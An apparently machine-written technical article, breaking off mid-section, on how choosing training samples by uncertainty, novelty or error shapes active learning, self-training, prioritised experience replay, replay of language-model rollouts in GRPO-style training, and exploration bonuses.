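# How choosing training samples by uncertainty, novelty or error shapes a self-training system

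## What does it mean for a system to choose its own training samples?

A machine-learning system learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to do better on a stream of samples. A sample may be a photograph with a caption, a maths problem with an answer, or a moment from a game with the points that followed. In textbook training, samples arrive in random order and count equally. In practice, engineers often let the state of the model influence which samples come next, because labels and computing time cost money and many samples would barely improve a given model. Sample selection means any rule that determines which samples a system trains on and how often.

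Most selection rules measure how unsure the model is about a sample, how different the sample is from its earlier training data, or how wrong the model was on it. All three are sensible guides to what the model still needs to learn, but they come wholly or partly from the same model whose faults the training is supposed to correct.

### The selection loop

Selection schemes differ greatly in detail but share a loop of four steps. The system gets a set of candidate samples, scores each one, selects some based on their scores, and then attaches a label or reward to the selected samples and updates its parameters. The update changes the scores, and the loop starts again.

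*ActiveAugment* (Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) describes a simple system that chooses training samples for an image classifier. For every image in a small batch, the system makes one altered copy per available transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness. It scores each copy by how uncertain the current model's prediction is and by how far the alteration moves the image in the model's internal representation. It then trains the model on the original and the highest-scoring copy. The copies need no new labels, because each inherits the label of its original. This assumes that the alteration leaves the label correct, which is true of flipping most photographs but may not be true of flipping a handwritten digit.

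The third step does not always have to take the highest-scoring samples. In *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training*, Jha, Leplat and Phan (2025) give each sample a weight proportional to exp(q/β), where q is its combined score. A small β puts nearly all the weight on the few highest-scoring samples, while a large β weights all samples almost equally.

What differs most between the common settings is how much of the loop depends on the model itself.

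| Setting | Candidates | Score and selection | Label or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer (a store of past experience) | The system's own past actions and their results | The system, often by its error | The environment, plus the system's own estimate of what comes later |
| Curriculum (a rule for which tasks come at which stage) | Usually a task set that people wrote | People in advance, or the system's current results | Usually an outside checker |
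| Active learning | An unlabelled pool or stream from outside | The system, often by its uncertainty | A person or other outside source |
| Classic self-training | An unlabelled pool from outside | The system, usually by its confidence | The system |

People write the rule in every row. The table lists "the system" wherever the system's current parameters determine the outcome. Broadly, self-training is any training in which the system supplies part of its own signal, whether labels, rewards, problems or the choice among them, so all four rows can count as self-training to some degree.

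Some methods combine more than one row. The survey of earlier work in *DART-ES* (2026) shows that curricula and filters that track a model's current performance are now common in training language models to reason. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) selects samples by the model's prediction of its own success. According to the settings in *DyJR* (2026), ExGRPO, a replay method for language models, favours problems of medium difficulty and replays, for each problem, the successful attempt the model was least uncertain about.

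### Three scores

Suppose a classifier gives probability pₖ to each possible answer k. The usual uncertainty score is the entropy of these probabilities:

uncertainty(x) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of a 50/50 prediction is 0.693 nats, or one bit. For a 99/1 prediction it is 0.056 nats, about a twelfth as much. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that puts 99% on the wrong answer also scores 0.056.

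A novelty score can be a distance to the nearest sample the system has already used:

novelty(x) = min over past samples z of d(f(x), f(z))

Here f(x) is the list of numbers the model uses to represent x internally, and d measures distance. Coreset, one of the eight active-learning strategies that Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi adapt, selects the samples for which this smallest distance is largest. Other novelty scores are based on how often the system has met a situation, or on how badly it predicts what it meets. Distances and counts can also be computed without knowing the correct answer.

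An error score does need something to compare with. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, the standard one is the size of the temporal-difference error, which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, write as

δ = Q(s, a) − [r + γ Q′(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of all future reward after action a in situation s. The target, in brackets, is the reward r received plus the estimate for the next situation, which is made by an older copy of the network and scaled down by a factor γ. For a classifier, the counterpart is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A model that gives 99% to the right answer has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives 99% to the wrong answer has a loss of 4.6. The error score therefore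 separates two cases that have the same entropy. It can do this only because it uses a target, and in the temporal-difference error, part of that target is the system's own estimate.

### Doubt that data can remove

A prediction can have high entropy because the outcome is random or because the predictor lacks knowledge. Someone who knows everything about a fair coin still gives 50/50 odds on the next toss, and this irreducible uncertainty is called aleatoric. A student who has never opened the textbook also gives 50/50 odds on a true-or-false question, but an hour's reading would change that, and this reducible uncertainty is called epistemic. Entropy alone doesn't distinguish the two, so a system that uses only entropy to select samples will keep choosing coin tosses no matter how many it has trained on.

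Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, sets out the standard way of splitting the two. Let Y be the answer, D the data so far, and J the hidden facts that govern the answers:

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew J, and the second, the mutual information, is how much knowing J would reduce it. Nobody knows J in practice, so engineers run several versions of a model and see how much they disagree. If ten versions all answer 50/50, the uncertainty looks like noise. If five answer 99/1 and five answer 1/99, the average is again 50/50, with entropy 0.693, but each version has an entropy of 0.056. The difference, 0.637, counts as reducible. BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), a widely used active-learning score, is this difference.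 *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) cautions that BALD estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove in the long run, and that the estimate can be far off.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data is added. Young's example has two regions. Labels in the first are coin flips, and the label in the second equals a hidden bit. All training samples come from the first region, so the model has one full bit of uncertainty about a label in the second, all of it epistemic under the formula. A single sample from the second region would remove that uncertainty, but a million more from the first would remove none of it. A selection rule can only rank the candidates it is given, so no ranking can make up for a pool that lacks the informative region.

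Young also proves that, under some kinds of training, the disagreement between model versions can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same. In the experiments, the measured disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty remained constant. *Position* (2025) argues that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the choice of model. When a straight line fits a curved relation badly, some researchers count the leftover scatter as irreducible because no line can remove it, while others count it as reducible because a curve would.

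### Selection changes the goal

It is natural to think of selection as a matter of speed, with the same destination reached sooner. The arithmetic does not bear this out. Training moves the parameters along the gradient of the loss ℓ, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Suppose the system draws sample x with probability s(x)/Z, where s is any score and Z is the sum of the scores. The average step then follows

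Σₓ [s(x)/Z] ∇ℓ(x) = (1/Z) Σₓ s(x) ∇ℓ(x)

If we treat the scores as constants for now, the right side is the gradient of Σₓ s(x) ℓ(x), up to a constant factor. So drawing samples by score is the same, on average, as visiting all samples equally and multiplying each one's loss by its score. Fujimoto and colleagues prove this for replay buffers. Liu and Li (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, derive the matching result for active learning, where the score is the probability of asking for a label.

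Sampling by error can change the prediction a system settles on. Suppose a system must predict a single value for a situation in which it has seen the outcomes 0, 0 and 10. With absolute error as the loss and uniform sampling, it settles on the median, 0. If it samples in proportion to its error, the same loss behaves like squared error, and the system settles on the mean, 3.3. If the loss is squared error to begin with, sampling in proportion to error makes it behave like cubed error, which pulls the prediction past the mean to about 4.1, closer to the outlier. Multiplying each sample's loss by an importance weight proportional to 1/p(x), where p(x) is the probability of drawing sample x, cancels this effect. Prioritised replay, which samples past experiences by how surprising they were, partially applies this correction.

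Uncertainty scores distort predictions less at any single input. Liu and Li show that as long as the score is positive and does not depend on the unseen label, the best prediction for a given input is still the true probability. The scores do change how a model trades off accuracy between inputs. A model flexible enough to fit every sample can learn the same predictions under any positive weighting, but a more limited model fits the samples with low weight less well.

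Uncertainty sampling reduces the influence of confident errors. In ordinary logistic regression, an example on which the model gives 1% to the true label exerts a pull of 0.99 on the model's output, while an example on which it gives 50% exerts a pull of 0.5. Uncertainty sampling multiplies each pull, on average, by the example's entropy, giving 0.055 and 0.35. The confident error then has about a sixth as much influence as the uncertain example. A rule that selects only examples below some confidence threshold leaves the confident error out of training.

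### Asking about doubt, training on confidence

Active learning and classic self-training both start with a few labelled samples and a large unlabelled pool, but active learning tends to select the samples the model is least certain about, while self-training tends to select those it is most certain about.

In active learning, an outside source labels the samples the system picks. The model's own guesses never enter the training data, so a poor guess does no harm. The labeling budget should go to the samples whose labels would change the model most, and these seem to be the ones the model is uncertain about.

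Classic self-training has no outside source of new labels, so a model provides them. A first model, the teacher, learns from the labelled samples and then labels part of the pool. A second model, the student, trains on both sets and becomes the next teacher. The teacher's labels are called pseudo-labels, meaning labels that a model produces and training treats as correct. Wrong pseudo-labels harm training, and the teacher is presumably wrong more often where it is unsure, so the usual practice is to keep the confident ones.

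In *Uncertainty-aware Self-training for Few-shot Text Classification*, Mukherjee and Awadallah (2020) describe a trade-off. The student model learns little from samples the teacher model is already certain about, but an emphasis on hard samples can make it drift on noisy labels. They ran the teacher several times on each text with random parts of the network switched off, used the majority vote as the pseudo-label, and drew samples with a probability that favoured either low or high disagreement between runs. Their main results used the version that favours easy samples, which came within 3% of models trained on thousands of labels while using 20 to 30 labelled texts per class. *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also favours easy samples, discarding uncertain essays before the model trains on its own grades. With 32 graded essays, it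 reaches 91.2% of the performance achieved with about 1,000, but this figure reflects all three techniques together and does not isolate the effect of the filter.

Both ways of choosing samples make sense given who supplies the label. But when the model is confident and wrong about a sample, active learning tends not to request a label for it, and classic self-training adds it to the training set with the wrong label.

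### Rollouts, rewards and votes

The same choice now arises when language models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reduce the many algorithms in this family to a short recipe. The model generates several responses to each of some problems taken from a collection, an external source marks the responses good or bad, and the model is fine-tuned on the result. In RLVR, the external source is typically a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the model's code against tests.

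Each sampled attempt is a rollout. *F-GRPO* (2026) defines a problem's success probability as the chance that a fresh rollout is correct. The share of correct rollouts in an actual group, the success rate, estimates it. The popular algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024, then compares each rollout with its own group. In the notation of *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the group-relative advantage of rollout i is

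Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R holds the rewards of the group. With eight rollouts of which two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct rollout gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the update makes the former more likely and the latter less. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches nothing in that round.

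So the formula selects samples even when nobody has written a selection rule. Davis and Recht work out the weights that different training methods imply. Plain reinforcement learning raises the average success probability p, weighting gains on all problems equally. GRPO, for large groups, multiplies each problem's gradient by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05. Fine-tuning on correct rollouts alone gives a weight close to 1/p, which is 20 for the harder problem. With only eight rollouts, though, the model fails every attempt at that problem about two times in three, and the problem then produces no update. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these weightings to the plain one. They add a proviso that also applied to uncertainty sampling: a model able to solve every problem ends at the same optimum under all of them.

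All this assumes that trusted labels, answers or rewards come from a source outside the model. Where these are scarce, builders use substitutes, either pseudo-labels or rewards computed from the model's own behaviour, as *DE-Venus* (2026) describes. A common pseudo-label is the majority vote among rollouts. The share of rollouts that give the most common answer is the agreement rate, which is easy to confuse with the success rate. Suppose six of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 15, and 15 is correct. The success rate is 25% and the agreement rate is 75%. A checker that has the correct answer gives the two correct rollouts +1.73 each. A majority-vote reward gives those two −1.73 each and the six wrong ones +0.58 each, so it can reinforce the majority answer even when that answer is wrong.

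In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen samples per question and collected the cases in which every sample gave the same wrong answer. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but unanimous errors were about as common or slightly more common. For one Llama model on science questions, entropy over the sampled answers scored 0.88 at detecting the varying errors and 0.46 at detecting the unanimous ones, where 0.5 is chance.

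Reasoning at length does not solve the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the parameters identical. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded fell by a factor of 2.7, so majority voting did not become worse overall. But because the remaining errors agree with each other more often, a method that treats agreement as a sign of correctness is more likely to accept them.

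### Blind spots

Crossing the correctness of an answer with the model's confidence gives four cases.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is unsure** | Weak knowledge, which more training can firm up | Known unknown: the uncertainty score flags it |
| **Model is sure** | Mastered | Confident error, or unknown unknown: the uncertainty score does not flag it |

The labels for the two kinds of error come from work on deployed classifiers. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find web pages that a filter for offensive content would misclassify, with the highest bonus for its most confident mistakes. In a quarter of the errors they found, the filter had classified the page as harmless with full confidence. The errors also looked more like coherent areas that the filter had missed than scattered oddities.

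A blind spot is a region of inputs where a system makes confident errors, so its own scores do not flag them. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may learn only colour, in which case it will confidently label white dogs as cats. Blind spots vary between models. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model got unanimously wrong.

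None of the three scores is guaranteed to pick out the white dog. Its uncertainty score is low. Its novelty score may also be low, because a model that represents little besides colour will place it close to the white cats. Its error score is large if someone outside the system labels the picture "dog", but close to zero if the system itself labels it "cat". The central question is therefore whether sample selection corrects or reinforces a self-training system's confident mistakes.

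## What happens when past experience is replayed according to surprise?

An agent that learns by acting produces its training data one transition at a time. A transition is a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the agent updates its parameters once on each transition and then discards it. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, point out two drawbacks of this approach. Consecutive transitions resemble each other, while common training methods assume independent samples. The agent also updates only once on a rare event, such as the first point it scores.

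An agent with a replay buffer trains on random draws from its stored transitions, so each batch mixes old and new experience and a rare event can come up again. DQN (deep Q-network), an agent from the mid-2010s that learned Atari video games from the screen, kept its last million transitions. It trained on a batch of 32 for every four new transitions, so it replayed each one eight times on average. Every stored transition was equally likely to be drawn, including the many near-identical ones that the agent already predicted well. Schaul and colleagues proposed drawing surprising transitions more often.

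### The temporal-difference error

Surprise here means the size of the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the agent's estimate for an action and the target for that estimate. DQN calculates the target from the reward and the agent's estimate for the best action in the next situation. Suppose the agent values a move at 5, makes it, receives a reward of 1 and values the best next action at 6. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and the error is 1.4. The agent can then raise its estimate for the move towards 6.4 without waiting for the final score. The drawback is that only 1 of the 6.4 comes from the environment, while the other 5.4 comes from the agent's own estimate.

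Ideally, the agent would replay the experiences it would learn the most from. It can't measure this directly, so Schaul and colleagues use the size of the temporal-difference error, δ, as a proxy. This takes almost no extra computation, because the update already requires δ.

### The algorithm

Prioritised experience replay repeats four steps.

1. The agent stores each new transition with the highest priority so far, because it has not yet computed an error for it. This makes an early first replay likely.
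2. It draws transition i with probability P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, where pᵢ is the priority. At α = 0 all transitions are equally likely, and at α = 1 the probability is proportional to the priority.
3. It computes an importance weight wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions, and divides it by the largest such weight, so that no weight exceeds 1.
4. It computes the current error δᵢ, changes its parameters in proportion to wᵢδᵢ, and resets the priority to |δᵢ| plus a tiny constant. The constant leaves even a transition with zero error some chance of a replay.

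In the Atari experiments, α was 0.6, and β rose from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training. A second version of the algorithm sets each transition's priority to 1 divided by its rank in a list sorted by error, which makes this version less sensitive to outliers.

Take a buffer of four transitions, and ignore the tiny constant. The weights in the last two columns are for α = 0.5.

| Transition | Size of error | P, α = 0 | P, α = 0.5 | P, α = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Weight, β = 1 |
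|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 0.5 the errors become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.5. A's error is 64 times D's, but the agent draws A only eight times as often. With β = 1, each update on A counts an eighth as much as one on D, which cancels the difference in how often they are drawn. The average step points in the same direction as under uniform sampling but is only about a quarter as long. Active learning uses the same kind of correction.

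Even when the correction cancels the effect of prioritising on the average step, the agent reduces A's large error in many small steps, where uniform sampling would take a few large ones. Schaul and colleagues see this as an advantage with neural networks, whose gradients are only reliable close to the current parameters. They also argue that bias matters little early in training, when the targets are still changing, so they start β low. At β = 0.5, A still has 39% of the total influence on the average step, compared with 53% with no correction.

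A new transition, E, arrives and gets the same priority as A, 0.64, so A and E each have a probability of 0.35. If the agent draws E and finds an error of only 0.01, E's probability falls to 0.06.

### Why rare rewards are learned faster

Schaul and colleagues demonstrate the benefit in an artificial task called the Blind Cliffwalk. The agent faces n situations in a row and must choose the right one of two actions in each. A wrong action ends the attempt with no reward, and n right actions earn a reward of 1. The researchers filled the buffer by running every possible sequence of actions once. For n = 16, that gives 131,070 transitions, only one of which has a reward.

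All the agent's estimates start close to zero, and so do nearly all its targets, so only the rewarded transition has a large error. Uniform sampling selects it about once in 131,070 draws, while prioritised sampling selects it almost immediately. Once the agent has learned that the last step is valuable, the step before it becomes surprising, because its target now includes the higher estimate. The value spreads backwards one situation at a time. Prioritised replay needed orders of magnitude fewer updates than uniform replay to learn all the values.

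The agent in this task starts with wrong estimates along the whole path to the reward, but only one transition shows an error at first. The others look perfectly learned until the correction reaches them. Replaying by surprise can therefore expose errors that don't initially appear in the agent's own scores, provided the buffer contains a reward from outside to start the process.

On Atari, prioritised replay raised DQN's median score over 49 games from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Scores rose on 41 of the games. Adding it to Double DQN, a stronger version of DQN, raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%, and the agent matched Double DQN without prioritised replay in less than half the training time. These scores came from a single training run per game.

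### Stale, noisy and self-made errors

The agent updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition. Transition E, which scored low on its first replay, keeps that low score even if later changes to the network make the prediction for it badly wrong. In a buffer like DQN's, where the average transition is replayed eight times, one with a tenth of the average sampling probability is replayed 0.8 times on average and has about a 45% chance of dropping out of the buffer without being replayed. Schaul and colleagues suggest a bonus that grows with the time since the last replay. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes a method for replaying whole game levels that includes such a term.

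Noise causes the opposite problem. Suppose a slot machine pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. An agent that has learned the right estimate, 5, is still off by 5 on every stored payout, however often it replays them. With α = 0.6, it will draw each of these payouts 2.6 times as often as a predictable transition on which its estimate is off by 1, although more replay can improve only its estimate for the predictable transition. Agents that explore out of curiosity are drawn to unpredictable noise in much the same way.

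An error is hardest to detect when the estimates used to calculate it are also wrong. Suppose a door leads to a room with treasure, and the agent values both the door and the room at zero. Opening the door brings no reward, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, which matches the agent's estimate for the door. The transition gets the lowest possible priority, even though that estimate is badly wrong. As a partial remedy, Schaul and colleagues propose that when a transition produces a large error, the agent should also raise the priority of the transition that led to it. This helps a correction spread faster from the treasure to the door, but only if the agent has found the treasure.

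### Prioritisation with neural networks

Later studies of prioritised replay gave mixed results. Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, using a chain of 50 states with a single reward at the far end. An agent moved along the chain at random and had to learn how much future reward to expect from each state. They compared uniform replay with the full 2015 algorithm and with a simpler version that samples in proportion to error, without an exponent or importance weights.

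They also built a variant designed to resist noise, which trains a second estimator h to predict the average error in each situation s. It nudges h(s) towards each new δ and uses the size of h(s) as the priority. For the slot machine, errors of +5 and −5 average to zero, so a well-learned but noisy situation loses its priority.

When the agent stored a separate estimate for each position in a table, all three prioritised methods learned faster than uniform replay. With a small neural network the advantage shrank, and under the bare version the error rose before it fell. Panahi and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the agent replays the rewarded transition so often that the network, which generalises, also raises its estimates for neighbouring positions. Those inflated estimates would then enter the targets of other positions and create new errors, which lead to more replay. The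 initial rise in error was smaller when the copy of the network that computes the targets was updated less often, which supports this explanation.

Noise and outdated priorities explained less than one might expect. The average-error variant protected against a noisy reward in the chain, though not as well as the full 2015 algorithm. But when the agent had to choose its actions, no prioritised method consistently beat uniform replay, with or without that protection. Prioritising showed no clear benefit in four standard control tasks, with 100 runs per method. Recomputing all the priorities every ten steps did not help the neural networks either. These results come from small networks on small tasks, so they do not refute the Atari scores, but they show that a large error is an unreliable guide to what a network should train on next.

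### Separating noise from ignorance

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, keep the sampling formula and replace the priority. Their Atari agent has ten output heads on a shared network. Each head predicts a whole distribution of future reward, in the form of quantiles, and trains on a random half of the replayed transitions, so that the heads do not all learn the same thing. The average squared gap between the target and all these predictions then splits into three parts:

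total = δ² + E + A

A is the spread of the predicted distribution after averaging over the heads, and represents irreducible noise. E is the disagreement between heads. δ² is the squared distance from the target to the average of all the predictions. The method counts δ² and E together as reducible uncertainty. Disagreement alone would miss cases where all the heads agree on a wrong value, a risk that also appeared in Young's experiments with shrinking disagreement.

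The priority is

p = ½ ln(1 + (δ² + E) / A)

This is the information gained from one noisy observation. Suppose the uncertainty about an average has variance σ², and each observation has noise with variance v. After one observation, the variance of the uncertainty falls to σ²v / (σ² + v), and the entropy falls by ½ ln(1 + σ²/v). When the reducible part is 1, the priority is 1.20 if the noise is 0.1, but only 0.11 if the noise is 4. An agent that knows equally little about two quantities should therefore start with the one that gives less noisy data. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues report that using the reducible part alone did not work well in practice.

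With this formula, the slot machine's priority stays at about 0.35 instead of falling to zero, because each stored payout still differs from the average. This keeps δ² about as large as A, so their ratio is about 1 whether the machine pays out in cents or in thousands. A priority based on the temporal-difference error would grow with the size of the payouts.

The first test used five slot machines with the same average payout, 2, but increasing noise. Prioritising by temporal-difference error oversampled the noisiest machines. The new priority produced more accurate estimates, nearly as accurate as those of an agent that was given the true distance between its estimates and the averages. In a grid maze with random rewards near the start and a large, certain reward at the end, error-based replay again concentrated on the noisy squares. It still learned faster than uniform replay, but the new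 method learned fastest.

On 57 Atari games, the new method's median score stayed above those of the other methods throughout training, with large gains in Asterix and Chopper Command and smaller losses in Breakout and Krull. The most informative comparison was with a ten-headed agent that differed only in using the temporal-difference error as its priority, because the gain over that agent must come from the choice of priority. Each result is an average of three runs. The ten heads add about 12% to the time per iteration on a graphics processor.

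The treasure room is still a problem for this method. If all ten heads value both the door and the room at zero, they agree with each other and with the target, so the reducible part is zero. The method filters out noise better, but it cannot detect an error that all of the agent's estimates share.

### Replaying a language model's rollouts

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses each rollout only once, without replay. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the field as almost entirely on-policy, meaning that training uses only fresh rollouts from the current model. It explains that rollouts are relatively easy to produce, since they only require running the model. They are harder to produce when the model uses tools. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate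 that one round of training a search agent on 128 questions can take over 5,000 search calls.

Replay differs for language models in two ways. First, GRPO doesn't estimate future reward, so designers can't rank rollouts by temporal-difference error. They use the size of the reward or advantage, the success rate or the entropy instead. Second, a large model changes quickly, so it soon becomes unlikely to produce its old rollouts. Engineers can reweight each rollout by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one, but as the models diverge, a few rollouts get huge weights and the rest get almost none. Ma and colleagues show that the value of a stored set falls at least exponentially with the divergence between the two models. At a divergence of 1 nat, a thousand stored rollouts are worth at most 368 fresh ones.

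Stale priorities did more damage in Ma and colleagues' experiments than in Panahi's chain. When they prioritised stored rollouts by the size of their reward, performance fell below training without replay on all seven of their main tasks, though only slightly on some. They then multiplied each priority by exp(−age/τ), usually with τ = 500 training steps, which halves it about every 350 steps. With this decay, replay beat training without replay on all seven tasks. Their results show that giving old rollouts less priority helps, but not whether ranking by reward does, because they did not test uniform replay.

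Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, tested uniform replay as well as prioritized replay. Their method prioritizes rollouts by the size of their group-relative advantage. If one rollout in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so replay favours rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones. Updating these values would require generating the whole group again, so the buffer instead deletes every rollout older than ten steps. With a limit of 60 steps, accuracy fell below that of training without replay.

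In *ExGRPO*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025) test the rule mentioned earlier, which favours problems of medium difficulty and replays the correct rollout with the lowest entropy. Half of every batch comes from the buffer. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Test | No replay | Uniform or random replay | Selective replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B model, six maths benchmarks | 45.3 | 46.1 | 48.3 |
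| Yoo and colleagues, 1.7B model, five maths benchmarks | 15.8 | 16.2 | 16.6 |
| Yoo and colleagues, 4B model, same benchmarks | 27.8 | 26.9 | 29.4 |
| Ma and colleagues, 7B model, search questions | 50.8 | not tested | 33.6 without age decay, 74.2 with it |

Uniform replay adds little in these tests and can do harm. Selective replay beats it each time, but the margins are less reliable than they appear. In the 4B test, the two methods also differed in how they stored rollouts and mixed them with fresh ones. The 1.7B comparison changes only the priority, and in a single run selective replay raised average accuracy by 0.4 points over uniform replay. It raised the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts by 3.4 points. One run with an 8B model showed no average gain over training without replay.

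The result for ExGRPO has a similar weakness. The method weights problems by a bell curve over the success rate, centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Success rates only run from 0 to 1, so the curve is nearly flat, and a group of problems with a success rate of 1/8 gets 93% of the weight of a group at 1/2. Increasing the standard deviation to 1.5 raises this to 97%, which hardly changes the sampling, yet the average score dropped by about two points. The most likely explanation is that scores vary by that much from run to run, and the gain over random replay is about the same size.

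Fatemi (2026, *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*) avoids stale rollouts by storing only each problem's success rate and generating new rollouts when the problem comes up again. But success rates go stale too. A problem the model always fails gets zero priority, so it would never return, even once the model could solve it. Fatemi therefore keeps such problems in a separate pool and retests three of them every ten steps. In a small trial with 1,000 maths problems, this scheme beat uniform selection at almost every checkpoint. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that replay can also make gradients less variable, but calls stable training an open challenge.

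### Right answers from bad reasoning

Replay also repeats errors that the reward check misses. ExGRPO checks only the final answer against the known one, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning enters the buffer as a success. Zhan and colleagues describe a "snowball effect", in which repeated training on such rollouts makes the faulty reasoning habitual. Their example is a model that inserts needless program code into its solutions to maths problems. On problems of medium difficulty, a larger model judged the reasoning valid 10 percentage points less often in correct rollouts that contained code.

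Those rollouts also had about twice the entropy of the others, 0.14 against 0.07, which is why ExGRPO replays the lowest-entropy rollout. Training on what a model already finds most probable narrows what it tries, so ExGRPO gives more weight to the improbable parts of a replayed rollout. Without that adjustment, its score fell to 41.2, below the score for training without replay. The entropy rule also works only while the model's bad reasoning has higher entropy than its good reasoning. An invalid argument that the model writes with low entropy, and that happens to end in the right answer, passes both filters, and each replay makes the model more likely to write it again.

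## Does seeking novelty widen what a system learns?

Replay can only repeat what an agent has already experienced, so it cannot give the agent a reason to open the door to the treasure room for the first time. An exploration bonus can. The agent earns extra reward for reaching situations that are new to it:

total reward = reward from the environment + β × novelty score

where β sets how much novelty counts. The bonus changes which experience the agent collects, and not just how often it trains on each piece.

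### Counts, prediction errors and distances

The simplest novelty score counts visits. Common bonuses are 1/n(s) and 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s. The 1/√n(s) bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, when the 1/n(s) bonus is only 0.01. With the slower bonus, an agent that has walked the corridor a hundred times gets ten times as much for entering the treasure room for the first time as for walking the corridor again, regardless of how valuable it thinks the room is. As more of the world becomes familiar, the bonuses shrink and the environment's reward becomes the main influence on what the agent does.

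Counting works only if situations recur exactly. On a game screen one changed pixel makes a new situation, so almost every count would be 1. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use prediction error instead. Their method adds two neural networks. The target network has random parameters that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x), which mean nothing in themselves. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent sees, and learns to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is whatever gap remains between its output f̂(x) and the target's:

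novelty(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The gap is small for screens like those the predictor has trained on and larger for others, so it shrinks with repeated visits without the system having to count them. A test on handwritten digits supported this. The predictor trained mostly on zeros, with some examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new images of it.

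Seeking novelty clearly widened what the system learned in Montezuma's Revenge, the method's best-known success. Rewards in this Atari game can lie hundreds of steps apart, and earlier methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half the rooms at best. An agent trained on the novelty bonus alone consistently found more than half, and one run reached 21 rooms. With the game's score added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

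Novelty can also be a distance in the system's own representation. Besides the nearest-sample distance, a common choice is the elliptical bonus, which Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, write as

novelty(h) = hᵀ M⁻¹ h, with M = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the new case, the hⱼ represent earlier cases, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. M measures how much past experience lies in each direction, so the bonus is large when h points in a direction with little past experience. If each situation is represented by a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others, the formula reduces to 1/(λ + n), where n is the number of earlier visits to that situation, so the bonus again depends on a visit count.

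### The noisy television

Many curiosity methods predict the next screen rather than describe the current one. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents with the squared error

‖g(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

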